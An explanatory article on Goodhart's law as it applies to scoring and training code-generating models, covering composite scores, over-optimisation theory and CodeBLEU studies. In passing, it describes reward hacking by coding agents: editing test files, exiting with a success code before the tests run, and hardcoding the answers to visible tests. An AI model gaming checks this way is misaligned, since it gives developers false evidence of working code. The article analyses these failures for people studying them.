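# Goodhart's law in automated code generation: when a composite score stops tracking what it was meant to measure

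## What is Goodhart's law, and what is a composite score for generated code?

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people use it to guide decisions. It matters for automated code generation because language models now write more programs than people can check by hand, so developers rely on automatic scores to judge programs, pick the best ones and train the next model.

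The *target property* is the quality a developer wants a program to have, such as meeting its specification. Developers can't measure this property directly, so they measure a *proxy*, a stand-in such as the share of tests the program passes. A *composite score* combines several such measurements into one number. According to Goodhart's law, optimising for the score will open a *gap* between it and an independent measure of the target property.

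### The law and its wordings

In 1968 the economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England, which asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people and firms in Britain would hold. The estimated relationship, published in 1970, looked stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank then used this result to argue for ending direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. A new system replaced the limits in 1971. Over the next two years broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the estimates predicted.

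Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the change of system itself, whereas critics blamed lax policy. Banks that were now free to compete for deposits offered so much more interest on them that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The equation for narrow money, which was not the Bank's main gauge, held up. Similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen to watch. Goodhart turned that pattern into "a jocular footnote" in a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The paper, which Goodhart (1984) reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the British experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

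The original wording of Goodhart's law is narrower than the version most people know. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original, in which an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's 1997 paraphrase omits "tend to", and the abstract of Goodhart (2006), on the European Central Bank, restores it.

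Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, made a similar claim in the same decade, and Manheim and Garrabrant allow that he may have been first. Campbell argued that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's footnote does not include the claim about distortion. Campbell's examples include a teaching experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test; the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. He also cites Soviet industry, where a nail factory with a target in tonnes made the largest nails and one with a target in units made the smallest. A composite score for code relies on Campbell's assumption that using several imperfect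 indicators together would ease the problem, though he added that an earlier critic of performance measures doubted it.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin (McIntyre, 2000). A year before her paper, Hoskin had written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

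Taken literally, this version is probably too strong. A blog post titled *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have believed that every target ruins its measure. The 1975 wording supports a weaker reading, that measures tend to fail under pressure. On that reading, how far a particular score for code has diverged from quality is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the score and the amount of pressure on it.

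Goodhart has since taken the law into machine learning. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a predictor that learns from clean data and then meets people who can alter their own data at a known cost. There, as with the banks, people who react to the measure supply the pressure. A code generator needs no such people, because a search or a training run that pushes the score upwards is pressure enough. (Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law by mechanism.)

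### What the scores measure

Most scores for code start from *unit tests*, small programs that call a piece of code with a chosen input and check the result. A test for a sorting function might pass it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3.

Such tests yield two numbers. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks on which a model's single attempt passes every test. The *partial pass rate* is the share of a task's tests that one program passes. A program that passes nine tests out of ten has a partial pass rate of 0.9 but counts as a failure in pass@1. *ASTOR* (2026), a method for training one model on several coding tasks at once, uses the partial pass rate in its reward for code generation and counts timeouts and crashes as failed tests.

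Partial credit exists mainly to help training. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, point out that test-based rewards often give zero both to a program that is nearly right and to one that does not parse, which leaves a model little to learn from early on. But a plain ratio of tests passed treats all tests alike, so a program can earn most of its score from the easy ones. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) corrects for this by giving harder tests larger weights. Three models of differing strength attempt each task, and their pass rates are used to sort its tests into easy, medium and hard. In an invented example where six easy tests have weight 1 and four hard ones have weight 2, a program that passes only the easy tests scores 6/14, or 0.43, where the plain ratio would give it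 0.6.

Other measurements don't require tests. A compiler or parser checks whether the code is well formed. A *static analyser* examines the source text without running it. For example, the Ruff linter checks Python code for syntax errors, common logical mistakes and possible security holes. Run time serves as a proxy for efficiency. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, sorts signals by source. Some come from tools such as compilers and test runners, which give the same result every time, and others from comparing the code's text or structure with a reference solution. The rest come from learned evaluators, which are models that score qualities such as readability and may drift as the models being scored change.

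The argument for combining these measures is that a program can score well on any one of them and still have a serious fault. Masud and colleagues observe that a program may compile but fail its tests, meet its functional requirements but expose a security flaw, or behave correctly but be slow or unreadable.

Tasks drawn from real software repositories have their own scoring rule. The best-known collection, SWE-bench, uses resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write the change. The change counts as a solution only if it passes every test in two sets. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which builds a regularly updated benchmark on the same plan, explains how to find both sets by running the project's test suite before and after the human developer's fix. Tests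 that failed before the fix and pass afterwards check that the issue is resolved. Tests that passed both times are regression tests, which check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

### Three ways to combine measurements

The simplest composite is a *weighted sum*. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) adds four terms with tunable coefficients: the unit-test result, the linter's findings, optional task-specific measures, and a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself so that training stays stable. The last term doesn't measure the program, so the total is not purely a score for code. Ouyang and colleagues put the measurements on the same scale before adding them, so that none dominates merely because its raw numbers are larger.

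A *gate* is a condition that must hold before any other part of the score counts. *ASTOR* has one for exercises in which the model predicts a function's input or output. An answer in the wrong format gets −0.1 whatever its content, and only a well-formed answer is checked for correctness. Masud and colleagues cite Posterior-GRPO, a training method that also rewards the model's written reasoning, but only when the resulting code runs correctly.

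The third way is to require that *all conditions hold*, as SWE-bench does. The result is pass or fail, with nothing in between.

The choice can decide which program ranks first. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for tests, 0.3 for the analyser and 0.2 for style. Program A passes 60% of its tests and scores 1 on the other two measures. Program B passes all of its tests but scores 0.6 from the analyser and 0.5 for style.

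| Program | Tests (0.5) | Analyser (0.3) | Style (0.2) | Weighted sum | Gate: all tests must pass | Full marks required on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 | fail |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | fail |

The weighted sum ranks A above B, even though A fails four tests in ten. The tests add 0.20 less to A's score than to B's, but the analyser and style together add 0.22 more. A weighted sum always lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another, and whoever chose the weights may not have had this trade in mind. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If the weight on tests rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and the other two shrink in proportion, B leads by 0.793 to 0.788.

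A gate that gives zero to any program that fails a test stops A from making up for its failures with other marks, so A scores zero and B keeps its 0.78. Masud and colleagues recommend such a correctness filter where the code can run and testing takes little effort, and a normalised sum where the code cannot run, as with fragments of unfinished programs. The gate loses the information that partial credit was meant to provide, because a program that passes 60% of its tests scores the same as one that passes none. Requiring full marks on every measure would give both A and B zero, so it could not separate them. A gate also does not improve the tests, so if they miss a bug in B, B still passes them all.

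### What people do with a score

The mildest use of a score is *reporting*, in which a developer runs a finished model on a benchmark and publishes the result. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scores on the human-checked 500-task version of SWE-bench became standard in the release notes of leading models, and OpenAI also used them to forecast what its models would soon be able to do. OpenAI has since stopped reporting them. Published scores also put pressure on development, though slowly and through people, who keep the benchmark in mind when they decide what to work on next.

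*Selection* applies the score to individual programs. In *best-of-n*, a model writes n candidate programs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. DeepSWE, a coding agent in the survey by Masud and colleagues, learns from test results and then uses a learned verifier to choose among candidates.

*Training by reinforcement learning* uses the score to change the model itself. In the widely used algorithm GRPO, the model writes a group of programs for one task, the programs are ranked by score, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely in future. Ouyang and colleagues run up to 719 such steps. The model learns to do whatever raised the score, intended or not, and does it on other tasks too.

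One set of tests can serve all three purposes, but the developer then has no independent measure for detecting a gap.

### Held-out tests and fresh tasks

Held-out tests and fresh tasks are two common ways to get an independent measure back, and readers often confuse them. *Held-out tests* are further tests of the same task that the developer keeps from the model and uses only to judge the result. They reveal code that satisfies little beyond the *visible tests*, which the model can run, or earns reward on, while it writes the code. *Fresh tasks* are whole tasks that the model cannot have seen in training because they are new or private. They reveal whether a model did well on earlier tasks because it already knew the answers.

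An agent on SWE-bench works from the specification and the repository and faces "tests it never sees" (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026). But the issues and the human fixes have been public for years, and a model that remembers a fix will pass the hidden tests with it. *Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam, which is close to what the Texarkana contractors did.

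A score can also mislead when the task is new but the agent can see all the tests used for scoring. The agent can then write a program that returns the expected answers for exactly those test inputs. Such a program doesn't rely on a memorized solution, but it is useless for any other input.

Whether a task is fresh also depends on the model. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* uses issues with known creation dates, so a task is fresh for a model whose training data ended before the issue was created, but may not be fresh for a later model.

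Ouyang and colleagues report scores for the model Qwen2.5-Coder on both kinds of check. Before any of their training, it scores 0.884 pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 0.841 on HumanEval+, which adds tests for edge cases to the same problems. The extra tests catch faults that the original ones miss. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent problems meant to limit contamination, the same model scores 0.297. That drop cannot all be attributed to memorization, because the LiveCodeBench problems differ from HumanEval's in kind as well as in date.

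## Why does optimising a score pull it away from quality?

Any proxy for quality overrates some programs, and optimisation tends to select those programs. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind this. Under one, quality keeps rising but more slowly than the score, while under the other three it can stall or fall.

### Four mechanisms

In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing the highest score also selects for noise in the measurement. Suppose a developer times 100 versions of a program, once each, on a busy machine and keeps the fastest. The winner is probably a fast program, but it probably also ran when the machine was less busy, so a second timing will usually be slower. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no measure is exact.

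*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches programs unlike those the measure worked for. Among ordinary programs, shorter functions are often easier to read, but the shortest possible function may be one line of unreadable tricks. The developer may have fitted the measure to too narrow a range of programs, or a different relationship between score and quality may hold beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

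*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't improve quality. Well-commented programs may have fewer bugs, because careful programmers both comment and test. Someone choosing between existing programs could therefore use comments as a rough guide. But telling a model to write more comments doesn't remove bugs, so comments stop being a guide to quality.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed live ones. A coding agent that earns reward for passing tests could similarly edit the test files. The effect is the same whether or not the agent has goals in any deep sense.

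The mechanisms often occur together, and not everyone counts all four as Goodhart's law. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that the regressional mechanism may just be the unavoidable loss from using an imperfect measure, whereas the law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The arithmetic partly supports this objection.

### Ordinary noise

Let a program's score be U = V + E, where V is its quality and E is the error in the score. Assume that V and E are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Because V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, their expected values given U are equal. These expected values add up to U, so a program with score U has an expected quality of U/2. For normal distributions with other variances, quality's expected share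 of an above-average score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula in an appendix.

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n programs. The score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of ten standard normal draws is 1.54 on average, so the highest-scoring of ten programs has an expected score of about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 and an expected quality of 1.09. With 100 programs, the expected score rises to about 3.55 and the expected quality to 1.77.

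The gap has grown from 1.09 to 1.77, yet quality has risen too. A developer should still keep the top-scoring program, and the only mistake would be to treat its score as an accurate measure of its quality. The score does become less useful for telling good candidates apart. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all programs, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score.

Noise of this kind cannot explain a decline in quality. Gao and colleagues note that if regressional Goodhart were the only mechanism, true reward would always rise with the proxy, but in their experiments they saw true reward fall.

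### Rare, large errors

The result changes if a few programs have enormous scoring errors. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by exiting with a success code before any test runs, and outscores every program that doesn't. Best-of-n then returns an exploit whenever the candidates include one. The chance of having no exploit among the candidates is 0.999 to the power n, which is 90% for 100 candidates and 37% for 1,000. The table shows the expected quality of the winner in this invented case.

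| Candidates (n) | Normal errors only | With exploits of average quality (0) | With exploits of very low quality (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

When the pool contains exploits, quality first rises and then falls as optimisation increases. The developer gets little warning, because they have a 95% chance of seeing no exploits if they inspect 50 random candidates.

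Theorists study the same effect with *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the expected quality of candidates above a score threshold approaches the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. Almost all of a very high score then comes from the error. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

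El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace how the quality of the selected programs changes on the way to that limit when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, it rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, which have heavier tails, it rises and then drops steeply back to the average. Score and quality can also become negatively correlated among the top candidates, because a low-quality program needs a larger error to clear the threshold, and larger power-law errors tend to overshoot it by more.

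A score can correlate highly with quality overall and still be unsafe for strict selection. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a score with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for keeping about the top 14%, roughly the best of seven, and that keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normally distributed, 0.99 would be ample.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, name the possible outcomes as optimisation increases:

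- *No Goodhart*: the score stays informative and quality goes to its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation between score and quality among the selected candidates fades to zero, but quality still goes to its maximum.
- *Weak*: quality stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: quality goes to its minimum.

On these definitions, normal errors are the benign case, exploits of average quality are the weak case, and exploits that are also the worst programs in the pool are the strong case. The terms are not yet settled. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law strong when the correlation turns negative, so their power-law case counts as strong even though quality only returns to average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also uses the sign of the correlation.

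Most of these theorems assume that error and quality are independent, which is doubtful for code. A program that tampers with the scoring instead of doing the task has a large error because it has no quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which low-quality items tend to have larger errors, and optimisation drives quality to its minimum. In their example, lighter tails make quality fall faster, the reverse of the usual pattern, so the weight of the tails alone does not determine how optimisation affects quality.

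Scores for code also usually have a maximum, such as 100% of tests passed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward can prevent the return to the average that they describe. But the score cannot distinguish between programs that reach the maximum. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 solves a hard task and one in 1,000 exploits the tests. Ten out of every eleven programs with full marks are then exploits, and generating more candidates will not change that ratio.

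### Measured over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models that answer general instructions. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

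They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimised model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it depends only on the number of candidates:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true (gold) reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b d)

Here a is the initial gain per unit of d, and b sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the slope, a − 2bd, is zero, and the peak's height is a²/(4b). At d = a/b the reward is back where it started. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 candidates, and the whole gain is lost at some 24 million candidates. Best-of-n moves along the curve slowly because KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

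For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d(a − b ln d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain or loss, so comparing their KL doesn't show which method has over-optimised more.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger answering model started from a higher gold score but over-optimised by about the same amount. Adding a KL penalty during training only had the same effect as stopping earlier.

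The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 candidates by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

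Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in *a* to regressional Goodhart and most of *b* to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were capable of it.

Later studies support parts of this account. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and finds that performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Past a certain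 point, more optimisation therefore doesn't improve performance without more data, and because of the logarithm, it takes a great deal more data.

None of the coefficients transfer to code. They describe how one learned model diverges from another on general instructions, whereas a test suite goes wrong for other reasons, such as a missing case or a flaw in the test runner. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for what people want. A developer can reasonably take from these experiments that quality may peak while the score is still rising, but not where the peak will be. (A later section covers measured declines in code quality.)

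Developers often add a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point, but the penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence by rarely producing a hugely overrated output. An output with reward t and probability c/t adds c to the average, however large t is. They also tested two open reward models and found rewards broadly consistent with light tails, so this may not have been a practical problem for such models in 2024.

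### When is a score safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A language model that writes programs is one example. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no two policies differ in this way, the proxy is *unhackable*.

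Ranking every program correctly isn't enough. Suppose a task has three possible outcomes: a useless program, one that passes half the tests, and a correct one. The partial pass rate gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. A user, who can do little with half a program, values them at 0, 0.1 and 1. The order is the same, but consider two models:

| Model | What it writes | Average score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
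| Cautious | always the half-working program | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bold | the correct program 40% of the time, otherwise the useless one | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Training that turned the bold model into the cautious one would raise the score and destroy three quarters of the value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Average reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation, so if the two rewards differ in how far apart they score policies, they will almost always rank some mixture of policies and another policy in opposite orders. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

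Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms, and the same arithmetic applies to a specification with three equally valuable requirements. If the tests cover two of them, a program with a higher test score is never worth less. If the tests cover only one, a program that meets just that requirement scores higher than a program that meets the other two, despite being worth less. Choosing one program from a fixed list resembles this finite case, while training falls under the stricter theorem because it shifts probabilities continuously.

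Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is very demanding. A pair of policies can make a proxy hackable even if no training run would ever move from one to the other, and a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and call it hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

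Developers who can't make a proxy unhackable can still limit how strongly they optimise it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes a theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", that even a proxy conveying little about the true goal can improve on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable optimiser would cause a disaster by pursuing the same proxy.

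### Why composite scores are exposed

The best argument for a composite is that averaging two measurements with independent errors halves the variance of the error. In the normal model above, this would raise the expected quality of the best of 100 programs from 1.77 to 2.05. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest this kind of aggregation as a promising remedy. However, averaging does not remove errors that the measurements share. For example, a program that exits before the tests run can pass all of them, and a static analyser may also find no faults because the program contains so little code.

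A weighted sum also lets easy gains substitute for hard ones, so an optimiser will pursue the easiest gains, whatever the weights were meant to express. With the weights from the earlier example of programs A and B, raising the style mark from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.10 to the total, as much as passing two more tests in ten. An automatic formatter might improve the style mark that much in a second, while passing the extra tests means finding a bug.

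Equal weights can cause the same problem. Skalse and colleagues show that giving three items one point each is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are 1, 1.5 and 3. In the second case, the first two items together score higher than the third, two points to one, even though they are worth less, 2.5 compared with 3.

Partial credit for intermediate steps adds another risk if an agent can collect it repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate step means the agent does best by staying at that step, because finishing the task brings one large reward and then a long period with none. Developers can avoid this by scoring only the final program, once.

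Attributes left out of the composite fare even worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an optimiser that improves some attributes of the world while all attributes compete for limited resources. They prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. Their illustration has four attributes whose squares may sum to at most 100. For code, these could be test results, speed, security and readability, each with a minimum of zero. A balanced program has 5 of each, totalling 20. If the score counts only test results and speed, the optimum is 7.07 for each of those and zero for security and readability. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1.

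The loss can be much larger if an omitted attribute can fall to a very low value. Security is an obvious candidate, since a breach can cost far more than the program was worth. But the argument depends on the attributes competing. If the same skill makes code both correct and secure, a model could improve on both, at least until it reaches a limit on time or length.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the idea into a number that a developer could estimate in advance. For each aspect of quality, their *distortion index* is

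λ × (weight in the score / true weight) + (1 − λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the score drives the model's behaviour. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and that correctness, security and readability truly matter in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A score that gives correctness 0.6, readability 0.4 and security nothing produces indices of 1.16, 1.8 and 0.2. The model then behaves as if readability were worth almost twice its true value and security a fifth. Wang and Huang also use the index to rank how much effort each aspect will receive, but that ranking is reliable only if the true weights are equal. In this example correctness still gets more effort than readability.

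They expect the problem to grow as coding agents gain tools. Each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another, and going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs that interact, the share of quality that the score covers shrinks towards zero. This assumes that each aspect of quality needs its own check at some minimum cost. One end-to-end test can check many combinations at once, so coverage may shrink more slowly than the theorem implies.

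## How closely do scores for code track its quality?

A score can be a poor guide to quality even before anyone optimises it. Researchers first judged generated code by its resemblance to a human-written solution and later by the tests it passed. Software firms often count how much code their developers merge. Studies disagree about how well these measures work, partly because some compare single programs and others compare whole systems.

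### CodeBLEU

For years the usual score for generated code was BLEU, which dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of the short runs of words in a translation, called n-grams, also occur in a reference translation, and it penalises output that is too short. On code it compares *tokens*, which are names, keywords and symbols. CodeBLEU, which Ren, Guo and colleagues introduced in *CodeBLEU* (2020), is a composite score that keeps BLEU and adds three measurements designed for programs:

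CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · keyword-weighted BLEU + γ · syntax match + δ · data-flow match

Keyword-weighted BLEU compares single tokens and counts keywords such as "return" five times as much as others. For the syntax match, a parser turns both programs into trees that show their grammatical structure without the names. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that the candidate also contains. The data-flow match does the same for links between variables that show where each value comes from. All four parts run from 0 to 100. Ren and colleagues weight them equally at 0.25 in their worked examples but recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which favour structure over wording.

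Ren and colleagues added the data-flow match to catch bugs such as a function that computes the mean of an array but ends with "return x" instead of "return y". That one wrong character makes the function useless, yet its BLEU score is 95.47 and its syntax match is 100. The table compares it with two of their other examples. The values marked with an asterisk are assumptions, under which about five in six data-flow links still match.

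| Candidate program | BLEU | Keyword-weighted | Syntax | Data flow | CodeBLEU, equal weights | CodeBLEU, recommended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but with different variable names | 75.71 | 76.46 | 100 | 100 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Returns the wrong variable | 95.47 | 95* | 100 | 83* | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Lacks a closing brace and uses an undeclared variable | 75.43 | 74.91 | 61.90 | 66.67 | 69.7 | 66.5 |

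With equal weights, the program that returns the wrong variable scores higher than the correct one, because changing a name prevents every n-gram that contains it from matching. The recommended weights put the correct program first, but only by three points. The last program would not compile, yet it still receives about two thirds of the maximum score.

### Why the correlations disagree

Despite such examples, Ren and colleagues found that CodeBLEU scores closely matched programmers' opinions. They tested three or four systems on each of three tasks: writing Java functions from descriptions, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. Ten judges rated the output from 1 to 5. The Pearson correlation between the systems' CodeBLEU scores and their average ratings was 0.977, 0.970 and 0.979 for the three tasks, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. For plain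 BLEU, the correlations were 0.967, 0.940 and 0.923.

Each of those correlations is calculated from only three or four points, one per system. Three unrelated points would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.979, positive or negative, about 13% of the time. The recommended weights come from the same few systems and raised the correlation on the first task only from 0.977 to 0.981.

The same score can also mean different things on different tasks. One bug-fixing system had a CodeBLEU of 83.9 and an average rating of 2.0, while a translation system with 82.7 had a rating of 4.0. A function with a small bug already looks much like its corrected version, so a system can probably score well while fixing very little.

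CodeBLEU tracks quality much less closely for single programs. In *CodeBERTScore*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) took programs that OpenAI's Codex had written for the HumanEval problems in four languages, and counted a program as correct if it passed all its tests. They measured how well CodeBLEU ranked programs for the same problem using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. CodeBLEU's τ was 0.496 for Java, 0.366 for Python, 0.261 for JavaScript and 0.175 for C++.

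A τ of t means that a share (1 + t)/2 of the pairs are in the right order. The correct program therefore had the higher CodeBLEU in about 75% of pairs for Java but only 59% for C++, where chance would give 50%. Zhuo (2023), in *ICE-Score*, ran a similar comparison on a sample of such programs and found lower τ values, ranging from 0.355 for Java to 0.157 for C++.

A simple model shows how both sets of results can be right. Suppose that correct programs score 10 points higher than incorrect ones on average, and that scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 17 points. A correct program then outscores an incorrect one 66% of the time, which is a τ of 0.32. Now suppose five systems solve 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of 500 tasks. Averaging over 500 programs reduces the random variation from 17 points to 17/√500, or 0.76 points, while the systems' expected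 averages are 2 points apart. The correlation between average score and pass rate is then about 0.97.

So even if a score only weakly tracks the quality of individual programs, its average can reliably show which system is better, provided the systems differ a lot. If one system in this model solves 60% of the tasks and another solves 62%, the better one has the higher average score only 57% of the time.

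Real results look similar. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) reports the average CodeBLEU and the pass rate of ten models on HumanEval. The correlation between the two, calculated from those figures, is 0.97, but two of the models solve only about 2% of the problems. Among the seven that solve between 49% and 67%, the correlation is 0.69.

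Averaging also does not remove errors that shift all of a system's scores in the same direction. In Naik's figures for MBPP, another set of short Python problems, CodeQwen1.5 has a higher average CodeBLEU than GPT-4 (0.306 against 0.267), although it solves fewer of the problems (62% against 80%). A model may score higher simply because its style is closer to that of the reference solutions.

Published comparisons are often between models with similar scores. Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, studied how large a difference in score has to be to be meaningful. They had programmers rate the usefulness of generated code from 0 to 4. The code came from two datasets: CoNaLa, which consists mostly of one-line Python answers to Stack Overflow questions, and Hearthstone, whose Python classes describe cards in a computer game. Because they had only five models to compare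 on CoNaLa and two on Hearthstone, they built synthetic models by replacing between 1% and 30% of a real model's outputs with better or worse ones. This gave them 81 models for CoNaLa and 29 for Hearthstone.

None of the six similarity scores tested matched the raters reliably when two models' scores were less than five points apart on CoNaLa, or less than two points apart on Hearthstone. CodeBLEU disagreed with the raters about 16.5% of the pairs of models on CoNaLa and 62.5% on Hearthstone. In about 72% of these disagreements on CoNaLa and 98% on Hearthstone, CodeBLEU showed no significant difference between two models that the raters could tell apart. On CoNaLa, for example, the raters gave one real model 40 out of 100 and another 27, but the models' CodeBLEU scores were 34.3 and 33.0.

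These percentages depend on how the synthetic models were made, and one-line programs contain little structure for CodeBLEU's structural parts to compare. More generally, an average hides how the scores are distributed, as Evtikhiev and colleagues also note. One CoNaLa task asks for code that joins a list of strings. One model's answer builds a set of the wrong letters, which is no help at all, but it earned a BLEU score of 48. A system that always scored 48 with useless answers like this would have about the same average as one that was perfect half the time and scored zero otherwise.

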